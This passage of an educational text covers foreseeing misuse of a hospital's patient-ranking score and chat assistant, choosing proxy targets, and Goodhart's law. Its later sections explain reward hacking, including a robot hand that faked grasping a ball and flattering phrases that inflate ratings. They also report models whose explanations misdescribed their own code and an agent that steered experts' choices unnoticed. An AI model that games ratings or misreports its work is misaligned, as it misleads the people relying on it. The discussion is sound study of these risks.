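It makes more sense to search for systems with the same function, such as those that rank people for scarce help, because searching for "nursing score" would find little. Idaho's officials, who felt unable to question a formula for disabled people's assistance, are a good precedent for coordinators who trust the ranking too much. For padded diagnoses, the group could look at insurance schemes that pay according to diagnosis, where staff have a similar opportunity and a stronger motive.

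A matching report shows that the team didn't just imagine a misuse, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the misuse doesn't happen. Journalists can only report what comes to light, and an insurer that quietly adjusted its prices would have good reason not to disclose it. NIST's draft is more useful here than a simple search because it also has developers record their predictions for earlier models and compare them with what happened.

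Finally, for each misuse, the team asks whether a different design would remove it. Sindre and Opdahl point out that the true cost of a function includes protecting against its misuse. If a function is desirable but not essential, and it makes a dangerous misuse possible, dropping it may be cheaper than defending it. A dashboard that shows managers every patient's score would be an obvious candidate for removal.

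The group could go further and have the system produce only a list of 800 patients for the coordinators to consider, with no score for anyone else. The manager could not then pick out the lowest-scoring third. Coordinators could still read a sample of the other files, since that requires no score. The manager could still cut care for everyone not on the list, but that would affect thousands of patients and attract much more attention.

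Other changes have drawbacks. If the group deleted the scores once coordinators had offered that month's places, an insurer could not obtain old scores, but nobody could check them for unfairness either. An archive that only an auditor can open might be a tolerable compromise. The group could make padding harder by counting only diagnoses backed by a test or a prescription. But patients who seldom reach a clinic also have the fewest tests, so this would hurt the people the score is already likely to miss. Having a coordinator check new diagnoses for patients near the cut-off would take more time but seems safer.

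Some choices about the assistant are easier. Many general chatbots can produce pictures, and a hospital that builds on one could switch this off because answering patients' questions doesn't require it. The group could also write into its purpose statement that the telephone line stays open. The insulin question is harder. If the assistant refuses to discuss doses at all, the patient may ask a general chatbot that has no connection to a nurse, so putting the patient through to a pharmacist would be better.

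### How NIST has model developers anticipate misuse

The hospital group knows roughly what its assistant is for, but the company that trained the underlying model may know only that people will use it for almost anything. NIST wrote its voluntary misuse guidelines for developers like this company. The guidelines cover "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models trained on broad data that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose serious risks to security or public safety.

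Developers begin this work before training, when there is no model to test. They forecast the model's abilities from *proxy models*, which are similar models already in use, and note how uncertain the comparison is. They then write *threat profiles*, which describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, how much the model would help with each task, and what harm would follow.

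A fraudster who wants to impersonate a bank has to find victims, write convincing messages, set up a false website, and move the money before anyone blocks the account. A language model would help a lot with the messages and probably with the website, but much less with moving the money. A developer that tested only whether the model could write a convincing message would learn about only one of these steps.

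For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST's draft concerns *marginal risk*, the risk that the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Fraudsters already had templates before chatbots, so a model adds risk to the extent that it makes fraud cheaper, more effective or possible on a larger scale, or lets more people attempt it. The developer also considers existing barriers, such as the bank's checks.

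The comparison prevents a team from blaming a model for information that anybody can find in a library. It would help the group with the case of the patient who practises describing pain, since lists of symptoms are easy to find and what the assistant adds is that it lets the patient rehearse at length and corrects mistakes. But the comparison works less well when many companies release similar models, because each company can correctly conclude that its own model adds little to what the others provide, while the total harm keeps growing. A developer could guard against this by also comparing the risk with what it was before any such models existed, though the draft doesn't require it.

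The draft is narrower than the AI Act's definition of misuse. It covers deliberate harm to public safety or national security and excludes accidents, so it leaves out the patient who trusts the assistant too much. It also leaves out smaller, specialised models such as the hospital's score, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse those too.

NIST does not appear to have finished the guidelines. It published the second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first, and took comments until 15 March that year. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still lists the agency as processing those comments. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) also calls the guide a draft in an update marked March 2026. The draft rests partly on an executive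 order that President Trump revoked days after the draft came out. Developers can still use the method, but they shouldn't describe it as settled US policy.

### Nudification

"Nudification" software turns a picture of a clothed person into a realistic picture of the same person naked. The underlying ability is ordinary, since a model that can replace a coat with a shirt can also replace it with skin if it has learned what bodies look like. People with enough skill could already fake such pictures by hand, but the software made it easier. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that gives away the first few images and needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait.

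Most of the victims appear to be women. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women. A general chatbot, rather than a specialised app, turned the problem into a political crisis. EU negotiators agreed on a ban in May 2026 after nudes produced by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused what Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* describes as global outrage. When the European Parliament approved the ban, Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who steered it through, said the apps existed to humiliate, degrade and objectify people.

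The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans providers from releasing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. A provider can also break the law without that intention if the system's design, training, abilities or user-facing functions make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

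The safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They have to take account of foreseeable misuse, including simple ways to get round them, and the provider has to correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A person or organisation using somebody else's system breaks the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

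While lawmakers were still negotiating, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decisions, argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems or bypass the safeguards. It was especially worried about open-source developers, who cannot control a model after releasing it. The final text partly addresses these concerns. It requires only measures that are reasonable for the particular system, and which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system.

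The makers of a dedicated nudification app needed no foresight, because the harm was the app's purpose. A team adding picture editing to a general chatbot could have foreseen the same misuse with perhaps ten minutes' thought. Its use case would be something like "the user uploads a photo and describes a change". This doesn't limit the photo to one of the user, and the system cannot verify that the person in it has agreed. The team could find this misuse without a trained model, because it follows from the function itself.

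NIST's January 2025 draft also documented this misuse, naming intimate imagery of real people as a harm that models were already causing. A company launching such a function a year later could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. A function inside a widely used chatbot reaches people who would never have looked for a specialised nudification site, so the existence of such sites would have been a poor argument that the chatbot added little marginal risk. NIST includes both the scale of misuse and the number of potential misusers in its assessment.

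The team could not have known how many users would try it, which wording would get past the filters, or whether the model would produce the pictures reliably. A team can judge on paper whether a misuse is foreseeable, but it needs a model to find out whether the misuse is reproducible. Even then, a realistic test might mean making intimate pictures of real people, which NIST gives as an example of an experiment that may be unethical. This makes early decisions more important, such as whether to accept photos of people at all and whether to keep nudity out of the training data.

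According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification sites remained available in the EU the day after the ban took effect. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which should deter a large company more than an anonymous website. The Commission's guidelines are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

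### Can anyone list the misuses of a general-purpose system?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that nudification looks easy to foresee only in hindsight. People can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, so any list of misuses will be incomplete, and a team that has written one may feel safer than it is. NIST concedes much of this in its draft, acknowledging that general-purpose models are hard to anticipate because people build them into systems the developer never considered, and that developers cannot reliably predict which dangerous abilities a new model will have.

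Dashti and Radomirović offer a partial answer. They agree that a team which tries to imagine every possible attack will get stuck, so they tie each misuse to a particular function. This works well for the hospital's assistant, which might answer questions about appointments, explain letters and remind patients to take their medicine. The team could go through those functions in an afternoon.

It works less well for the company that trained the underlying model, because that model's main function is to respond to whatever anyone types. Such a developer can start from the harms instead. There are countless ways to misuse a model, but far fewer outcomes as bad as a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or the sexual abuse of children. The developer can work backwards from each outcome through the tasks someone would have to complete to cause it, which gives a list of manageable length. The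 list will still miss harms that nobody has thought of, and it will tend to miss smaller ones that affect many people.

The law doesn't require a complete list either. The AI Act's definition covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee, and the nudification ban combines prevention with a duty to correct what the provider failed to prevent. NIST similarly expects developers to have a plan for adding threat profiles as they learn of new misuses. The sceptic is right that an incomplete list can create false confidence, so the hospital group should name someone now to collect reports of unexpected uses and keep the list up to date, and give that person the authority to switch a function off.

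## Checking what a predictive model is trained to predict

The hospital group's stated purpose is to rank by need, but its proposal still has the model predict cost. Cost would be the score's *target variable*, the recorded outcome that a predictive model learns to predict. It would also be a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for something the team cares about but can't measure directly. Most predictive models rely on a proxy somewhere, so the group has to find out whether this one is good enough, and it can do most of that before training the model.

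### How a goal becomes a target variable

An employer may want "good" salespeople, but a model must be trained to predict something specific. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that an employer who wants personable staff may settle for sales figures, because those are easier to monitor.

To see how such substitutions happen, one of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. The researchers describe a project at one of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp. CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people who want a loan but have bad credit or hardly any credit history. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

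People at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good, and the business team eventually settled on whether a dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different rules, so this meant predicting each dealer's decisions, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and these were ranges that its suppliers had defined in different ways. Then the business analysts pointed out that, according to market research and word of mouth, people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The goal of improving lead quality became sorting people into those above 500 and those below.

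That didn't work either, because many people had scores between 476 and 525, on either side of the cutoff, and the models could separate them only slightly better than chance. The data scientists considered buying more data from a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it first. The project stopped two months later. When the business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of low credit score from another, and no longer about what makes a lead good.

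Each substitution also changed who stood to gain. If the model had predicted dealers' decisions, almost everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would have repeated any prejudices in those decisions. The credit-score target might have kept people with scores below 500 from ever reaching a dealer, but it might also have led dealers to consider some applicants unlike those they had financed before. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously fairer. They found that the team never openly debated the ethics, and that its choice depended much more on what data it had and what further data would cost.

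So far, the hospital group has replaced the need for nursing with the care a patient receives, and then replaced that care with the bill. The second substitution is fairly harmless because bills follow care quite closely, but the first leaves out anyone who needs care and doesn't get it. As at CarCorp, the group is considering this target mainly because the billing figures already exist.

### What data scientists trade away

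CarCorp was a single project, but Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets. The interviewees balanced five criteria. They wanted a target to be valid, capturing the concept they cared about, and to be something the model could predict well. They also wanted it to be simple enough to explain and maintain, usable at other sites, and feasible with the staff and data they had.

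They were much stricter about accuracy than about validity. One would go ahead with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7, and several others had similar cutoffs. Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably because accuracy can be measured with a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. If so, a team under pressure will tend to compromise on validity first, and it may not notice, because its accuracy figures will look fine.

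One interviewee wanted to predict the complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. This was hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the measurements in the data. The relationship was so close that it was unclear whether the model had found anything new. The interviewee accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about using the model in a clinic.

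Guerdan and colleagues nonetheless defend this kind of improvisation. Data scientists can rarely collect new data, and working with what they have sometimes leads them to solutions that nobody would have planned. An online tutoring company had reading-test results from only a few schools, so it used pupils' performance on an early lesson as a substitute and checked this against the results it had. The hospital group could similarly have nurses assess a sample of patients, then check any target that is easier to obtain against those assessments.

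Sometimes no substitute works. A data scientist wanted to find undiagnosed coeliac disease among general patients and had a model that predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, so the data contained little information about everyone else. This problem was not visible in the accuracy figures. The team looked for a way round it, then dropped the project.

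The researchers recruited the fifteen interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how often teams choose bad targets. They do suggest that teams notice poor accuracy straight away but have to look for validity problems.

### When the error falls on particular people

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies ideas that social scientists use to measure things like intelligence or poverty. Nobody can observe need directly, so a team can only record something it assumes is related to it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that teams should state this assumption so that people can test it.

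A recorded figure is the true amount plus some error. Random error, such as a clerk's typing mistakes, mostly averages out over thousands of patients, but error that depends on who the patient is does not. Suppose two patients each need care that would cost $8,000 a year. One lives beside a clinic and receives all of it, while the other lives two hours away, attends half the appointments and costs $4,000. The better a model predicts cost, the more reliably it will rank the second patient below the first. Tests on new patients won't reveal this, because their costs contain the same error.

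Guerdan and colleagues found data scientists checking for several problems that social scientists have named, but without using the names. *Content validity* concerns whether a measure covers the substance of the concept. Cost falls short because it leaves out relatives' unpaid nursing. *Divergent validity* concerns whether the measure also picks up something unrelated. One interviewee was wary of using length of hospital stay as a sign of how ill someone is, because a patient may spend twelve hours in an emergency department due to a staff shortage. Cost has the same defect, since it depends on drug prices and the distance to a clinic. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the measurements. If the group acted on predicted cost, it would send nurses to patients who already receive the most care.

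### A care-management score that predicted cost

The best-known study of a badly chosen target is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a score very like the hospital group's, produced by a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs. A large American teaching hospital used the score to choose patients for an extra-care programme. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others in roughly the top half.

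The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Yet the algorithm did well at its stated task of predicting costs. Zhang and Coston (2026) note in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that it appeared well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients, largely because they had less access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

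To see how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same records, changing only the target. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new target reduced that gap by 84%.

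The study is strong evidence that changing the target can fix a problem that a more accurate model can't. But the number of chronic conditions is a proxy too, because doctors can only record the conditions they diagnose. If people who rarely see a doctor have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was probably larger than the measured one, and a model trained on the better target would still miss some of them. The count also measures illness, whereas the hospital group needs to know who needs help at home. A patient with four well-controlled conditions may need less help than one with only dementia.

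### When past decisions changed the outcomes

Suppose the group chooses a better target and predicts whether a patient will have an emergency admission or a serious fall at home within a year. Even if it records this outcome perfectly, it could still train a misleading model. Nurses have been visiting some of these patients for years, after coordinators selected those patients from doctors' letters. If the visits kept a very frail patient out of hospital, the records show a patient who did well. Zhang and Coston use the term *decision dependency* when past decisions have changed the outcomes in the data.

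A little notation makes the problem clearer. X is what the records show about a patient before the decision, such as age and earlier admissions. T is 1 if the patient got extra care and 0 if not. Y is the recorded outcome, here 1 for a bad year and 0 otherwise. A model trained on all the records estimates

E[Y | X],

the average recorded outcome among patients with the same X. But the coordinators want to know what will happen to people if they don't get a nurse. If Y(0) is the outcome a patient would have without extra care, the right target is

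E[Y(0) | X].

The average risk in past records can differ greatly from the risk without extra care. Suppose 1,000 patients have records that look the same. In the past, 800 of them got extra care, and 10% of those (80 people) fared badly. The other 200 got none, and 40% of them (also 80 people) fared badly. The recorded average is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%, but the risk without extra care, judging by the patients who had none, is 40%.

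Suppose the records also include another 1,000 patients, who were healthier and whom nobody considered sending a nurse, and that 20% of them fared badly. A model trained on all the records would predict a 20% risk of faring badly for these patients and 16% for the first group, so the nurses would go to the healthier patients.

The remedy in the example was to look only at patients who went without care. Zhang and Coston set out when this is legitimate:

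E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step requires *conditional ignorability*, which means that among patients with the same X, those who got care and those who didn't would have fared equally well without it. The second requires *consistency*, which means that the recorded outcome of someone who got no care is the outcome that person would have without care. There also has to be *overlap*, which means that some patients of every kind the model will score went without care. One patient's care also must not affect another's outcome. This assumption could fail if a nurse who visits a man with heart disease also notices that his wife is ill.

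A team can reach the same answer by giving each untreated patient a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a similar patient goes untreated, and giving treated patients a weight of 0. In the example the chance is 200 in 1,000, so each untreated patient counts five times. The 80 who fared badly then represent 400 of the 1,000, which is 40% again. A third method is to train on everyone with T as an input, then set T to 0 when making predictions.

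All of these methods depend on conditional ignorability, which is the hardest assumption to defend. Doctors' letters mention things that a database often lacks, such as that a patient lives alone or has started to forget her pills. Suppose the 800 got care because they were frailer in ways like these, and 60% of them would have fared badly without it. The true risk without care across all 1,000 would be 56%, since 480 of the 800 and 80 of the 200 would fare badly. Nothing in the records would show that 40% was too low. The group could reduce the problem by having someone code the main facts in the old letters and add them to X.

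The hospital has only 400 places for thousands of patients, so ignoring decision dependency would barely change most of its predictions. The errors would be concentrated among the patients who most resemble those who already had a nurse, and these are the patients competing for places.

E[Y(0) | X] is the right target only if the group wants to help the patients who would fare worst without a nurse, rather than those who would benefit most from one. The purpose statement implies this because it ranks patients by need, but the group should confirm that this is what it intends.

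### Whether language models set the problem up correctly

Many teams would now use a language model to write the code for a score like this. Zhang and Coston tested whether the models detect decision dependency in three settings: a child-welfare hotline that decides which reports to investigate, a health system that chooses patients for extra care, and an employment service that offers job training. In each, the correct target was the outcome without the intervention. The model received a description of the problem, a list of variables and ten rows of data, and had to write the code and explain it.

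The researchers tested eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model answered every prompt thirty times for each dataset, which produced 9,240 responses. Another language model graded the responses without running the code. One researcher also graded a sample by hand. For the newer models, the researcher agreed with the grading model's assessment of the code in 104 of 105 cases.

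The seven prompts differed in how much guidance they gave. The table shows the percentage of responses whose code estimated the right target.

| What the prompt added | Older models: child welfare | Older: healthcare | Older: employment | Newer models: child welfare | Newer: healthcare | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| How the intervention affects outcomes, and when people will use the predictions | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
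| The same, with the target stated briefly | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| The same, with a fuller definition of the target | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| The target in formal notation, and conditional ignorability | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An instruction to train only on untreated cases | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Formal target, assumption and procedure together | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

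Without guidance, even the newer models almost always got the healthcare problem wrong. They did much better on the employment problem, but its data come from a job-training experiment famous among researchers who study cause and effect. Zhang and Coston suspect the models had seen discussions of it in training. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in all thirty employment responses but in only seven of thirty child welfare responses.

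The prompt without guidance never stated that the team wanted the risk without intervention, so it's debatable how far the models were at fault for predicting the recorded outcome. But a team that hasn't noticed the problem will write that kind of prompt. A few sentences describing the setting in plain words were enough for the newer models, which gave correct responses 1,345 times out of 1,350 across the three prompts that included such a description.

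The hospital group's purpose statement explains how coordinators will use the ranking, but it doesn't yet mention that nurses already visit some patients and that these visits may keep them well. The group should add this, and say that it wants to know how each patient would fare without these visits.

The explanations were an unreliable guide to the code, since a reader could easily assume that the code solved any problem the explanation mentioned. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses explained that interventions affect the recorded outcomes but used code that didn't account for this, as did 40% of their healthcare responses and 14% of their employment responses. Many of these responses warned that the code didn't estimate the outcome without the intervention, such as earnings without training: all 21 for employment, 63 of the 86 for child welfare, but only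 25 of the 60 for healthcare.

With the plain-language prompts, about 8% of the older models' responses claimed to estimate the right target when their code didn't, or described their code wrongly. Only 2 of the newer models' 1,350 responses did either. When the prompt told the newer models to train on untreated cases, their code was always correct, but only 21% of their responses named any assumption this depended on, compared with 2% of the older models' responses. The team would have to work out for itself that the method fails if the doctors' letters contained something the records don't.

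Zhang and Coston recommend reading the code to see which column it treats as the outcome, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it makes predictions. They haven't tested whether this advice helps real teams or whether models detect a bad proxy. In their healthcare setting the outcome was cost, so even a response they marked as correct would have predicted the wrong thing for the hospital group.

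### How often experts follow an agent's choice

A team may expect its own analysts to catch a poor target. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still decides what to measure when an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 analysts experienced in estimating causes and effects.

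Each analyst worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. One decision was whether to measure the outcome as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

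Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report 92% for the outcome measure alone. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% of analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

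The coin flip for the recommendation itself had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. But the options the agent had favoured in the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it's weaker evidence than the 86% figure, but it makes sense that someone who steers the choice of measure will also influence the conclusion.

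Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't wrong to agree, and the trial can't show whether they would have accepted an outcome measure as poor as cost. They were also new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. Experienced nurses might resist more. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They had also told the agent to take sides, which makes it more one-sided than an ordinary assistant. However, KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many hospitals ask the same agent what to predict, they may all get the same answer and each believe it was their own idea.

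### Tests to run before training

The hospital group can run the following tests with last year's records and some of its nurses' time.

1. Write down every substitution between the goal and the column of data, and name who drops out at each. For cost, patients who can't reach a clinic drop out when care replaces need, as do those whose relatives nurse them for nothing.

2. Pretend that the model is perfect. The group can list the 400 patients who actually cost the most last year and mix them with 400 others. Nurses who don't know the costs then assess all 800, with a phone call or a visit when the file is thin. If they find many patients with greater need among the others, a better model won't help, because even perfect predictions of cost would pick the wrong people. The group should repeat this with emergency admissions as the target.

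3. Compare patients with equal need. Among patients whom the nurses judge to need the same amount of help, those in remote or poor districts should cost about as much as the rest. If they cost less, the score will pass them over, as the American algorithm passed over Black patients.

4. Find the past decisions that could have changed the outcome. Here T is whether a patient already had a home nurse. The group should count how many of its frailest patients went without one, because if there were hardly any, it has no sound way to estimate their risk without care. It should also check what the doctors' letters contained that the records don't.

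5. Check that the people with a recorded outcome resemble the people whom the model will score. This was the flaw in the coeliac project. If the group's existing assessments of need cover only patients who already had a nurse, it can't train the score on them.

6. Choose a target before asking an AI agent. Two people can each write down a preference and a reason, and then ask the agent for the best case for every alternative. Turner similarly suggests having the agent explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

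Cost would probably fail the first three tests. Emergency admissions would do better, but they miss people who struggle at home without calling an ambulance. Nurses' assessments come closest to the purpose statement, but the group would have to pay for new ones. Assessing 1,000 patients drawn at random from those without a nurse, at an hour each, would take more than half of one nurse's working year. The group wouldn't have to wait another year for results, because the nurses could judge how much help each patient had needed over the past twelve months, and the model could learn to predict this from records of the year before that. A thousand patients may be too few for a complicated model, but they should be enough to try a simple points formula.

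## Checking an objective that the system will maximise

The hospital group's score would only predict what patients cost, and training it wouldn't change those costs. Training the chat assistant, however, would keep changing its answers in whatever way raised patients' ratings.

If the developers tune the assistant to earn high ratings, a five-star rating for a bad answer makes the assistant more likely to give that kind of answer again. The rating would do little harm if a nurse only checked the ratings once a month to see how the assistant was doing, because it would barely move the average.

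### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people rely on them for control. People now usually quote a broader version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens and notes that they often occur together.

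*Regressional* Goodhart happens with any imperfect measure, because selecting the options with the highest scores also selects for errors that raised those scores.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, longer medical answers may be better up to a point, because very short ones leave things out, but an assistant tuned towards length will go past that point.

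*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing what it was supposed to reflect, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades. Patients often say thank you after good help, but an assistant that asked for thanks would get more of them without being more helpful.

*Adversarial* Goodhart happens when other people respond to the measure for their own reasons. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Doctors would be doing something similar if they recorded extra diagnoses to move a patient up the hospital's ranking.

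### How much of a high rating is real

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Let U be how much an answer really helps a patient, e the error in the patient's rating, and V the rating itself, so that

V = U + e.

All three are measured from their averages, so each has a mean of zero. U and e are assumed to be independent and normally distributed. The group wants to know how much help to expect from an answer rated v.

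Split U into a part proportional to the rating, bV, and a remainder, U − bV. Choose b so that the remainder is uncorrelated with V, which requires

cov(U, V) = b × var(V).

Since U and e are independent, cov(U, V) is just var(U), and var(V) is var(U) + var(e). So

b = var(U) / (var(U) + var(e)).

The remainder and V are jointly normal, so being uncorrelated makes them independent. Knowing the rating therefore leaves the remainder's expected value at zero, and

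E[U | V = v] = v × var(U) / (var(U) + var(e)).

If the rating error and the real helpfulness have equal variance, only half the apparent gain is real on average, so an answer rated two points above average is likely to be about one point more helpful than average. If the error has three times the variance of the real helpfulness, only a quarter of the gain is real on average.

This loss is unavoidable but fairly mild. The fraction is always positive, so a higher rating still means more help on average. The group should therefore choose the highest-rated answer, but expect it to help less than its rating suggests.

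Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the same formula to show a worse problem in their experiments. Developers who tune a chatbot on people's preferences usually train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then tune the chatbot to score well on it. Repeatedly asking people was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people's true judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, and then scored the results with the large model.

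If normally distributed error had been the only problem, the true score would have kept rising with the smaller models' scores. It rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which puts the peak at a larger d.

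Gao and colleagues think that extremal Goodhart explains most of the fall, because optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model has learned to judge. In other experiments, they had seen chatbots write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They also found that a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little, which matters to a hospital group that may collect only a few ratings a day. The models dated from 2022, so the group shouldn't rely on the exact numbers. The experiment also left out the problem that patients can like an answer that is bad for them, because its stand-in judge was right by definition.

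### When the system can act on the measure

The calculation above relies on the assumption that very large errors almost never happen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes.

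A system that can influence the measure may find errors of this size. Suppose again that real help and ordinary error each have a standard deviation of one point, but now one answer in a thousand contains a flattering phrase that adds ten points to its rating, regardless of its quality. An answer rated four points above average almost certainly lacks the phrase, so by the formula, its expected real help is two points. An answer rated ten points above average almost certainly contains the phrase, which accounts for all ten points, so its expected real help is zero. Someone reading a thousand answers would see the phrase about once and ignore it, but training that maximised ratings could put it in every answer.

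Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare *policies*, which are rules for what a system does in each situation. If J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns, a proxy is *hackable* when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

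J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes the real result worse. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, raising its score never leaves the house with fewer clean rooms. If it earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

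Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system could adopt any policy, including ones that act partly at random, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A proxy counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise its score while lowering the true reward, even if training would never find that change, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which a system is reward hacking if optimising the proxy makes it do worse than some baseline on the true reward. For the hospital's assistant, the obvious baseline is the version before tuning, so the group should keep a copy of it.

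Researchers treated reward hacking as a curiosity until it became a commercial problem. In 2002 researchers described an evolutionary search that was meant to design an oscillator but instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. A simulated robot hand, trained on people's judgements of what they saw, learned to place itself between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The robot hand is closest to the hospital's case, because patients also judge an answer by how it looks to them.

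### A chatbot tuned to please

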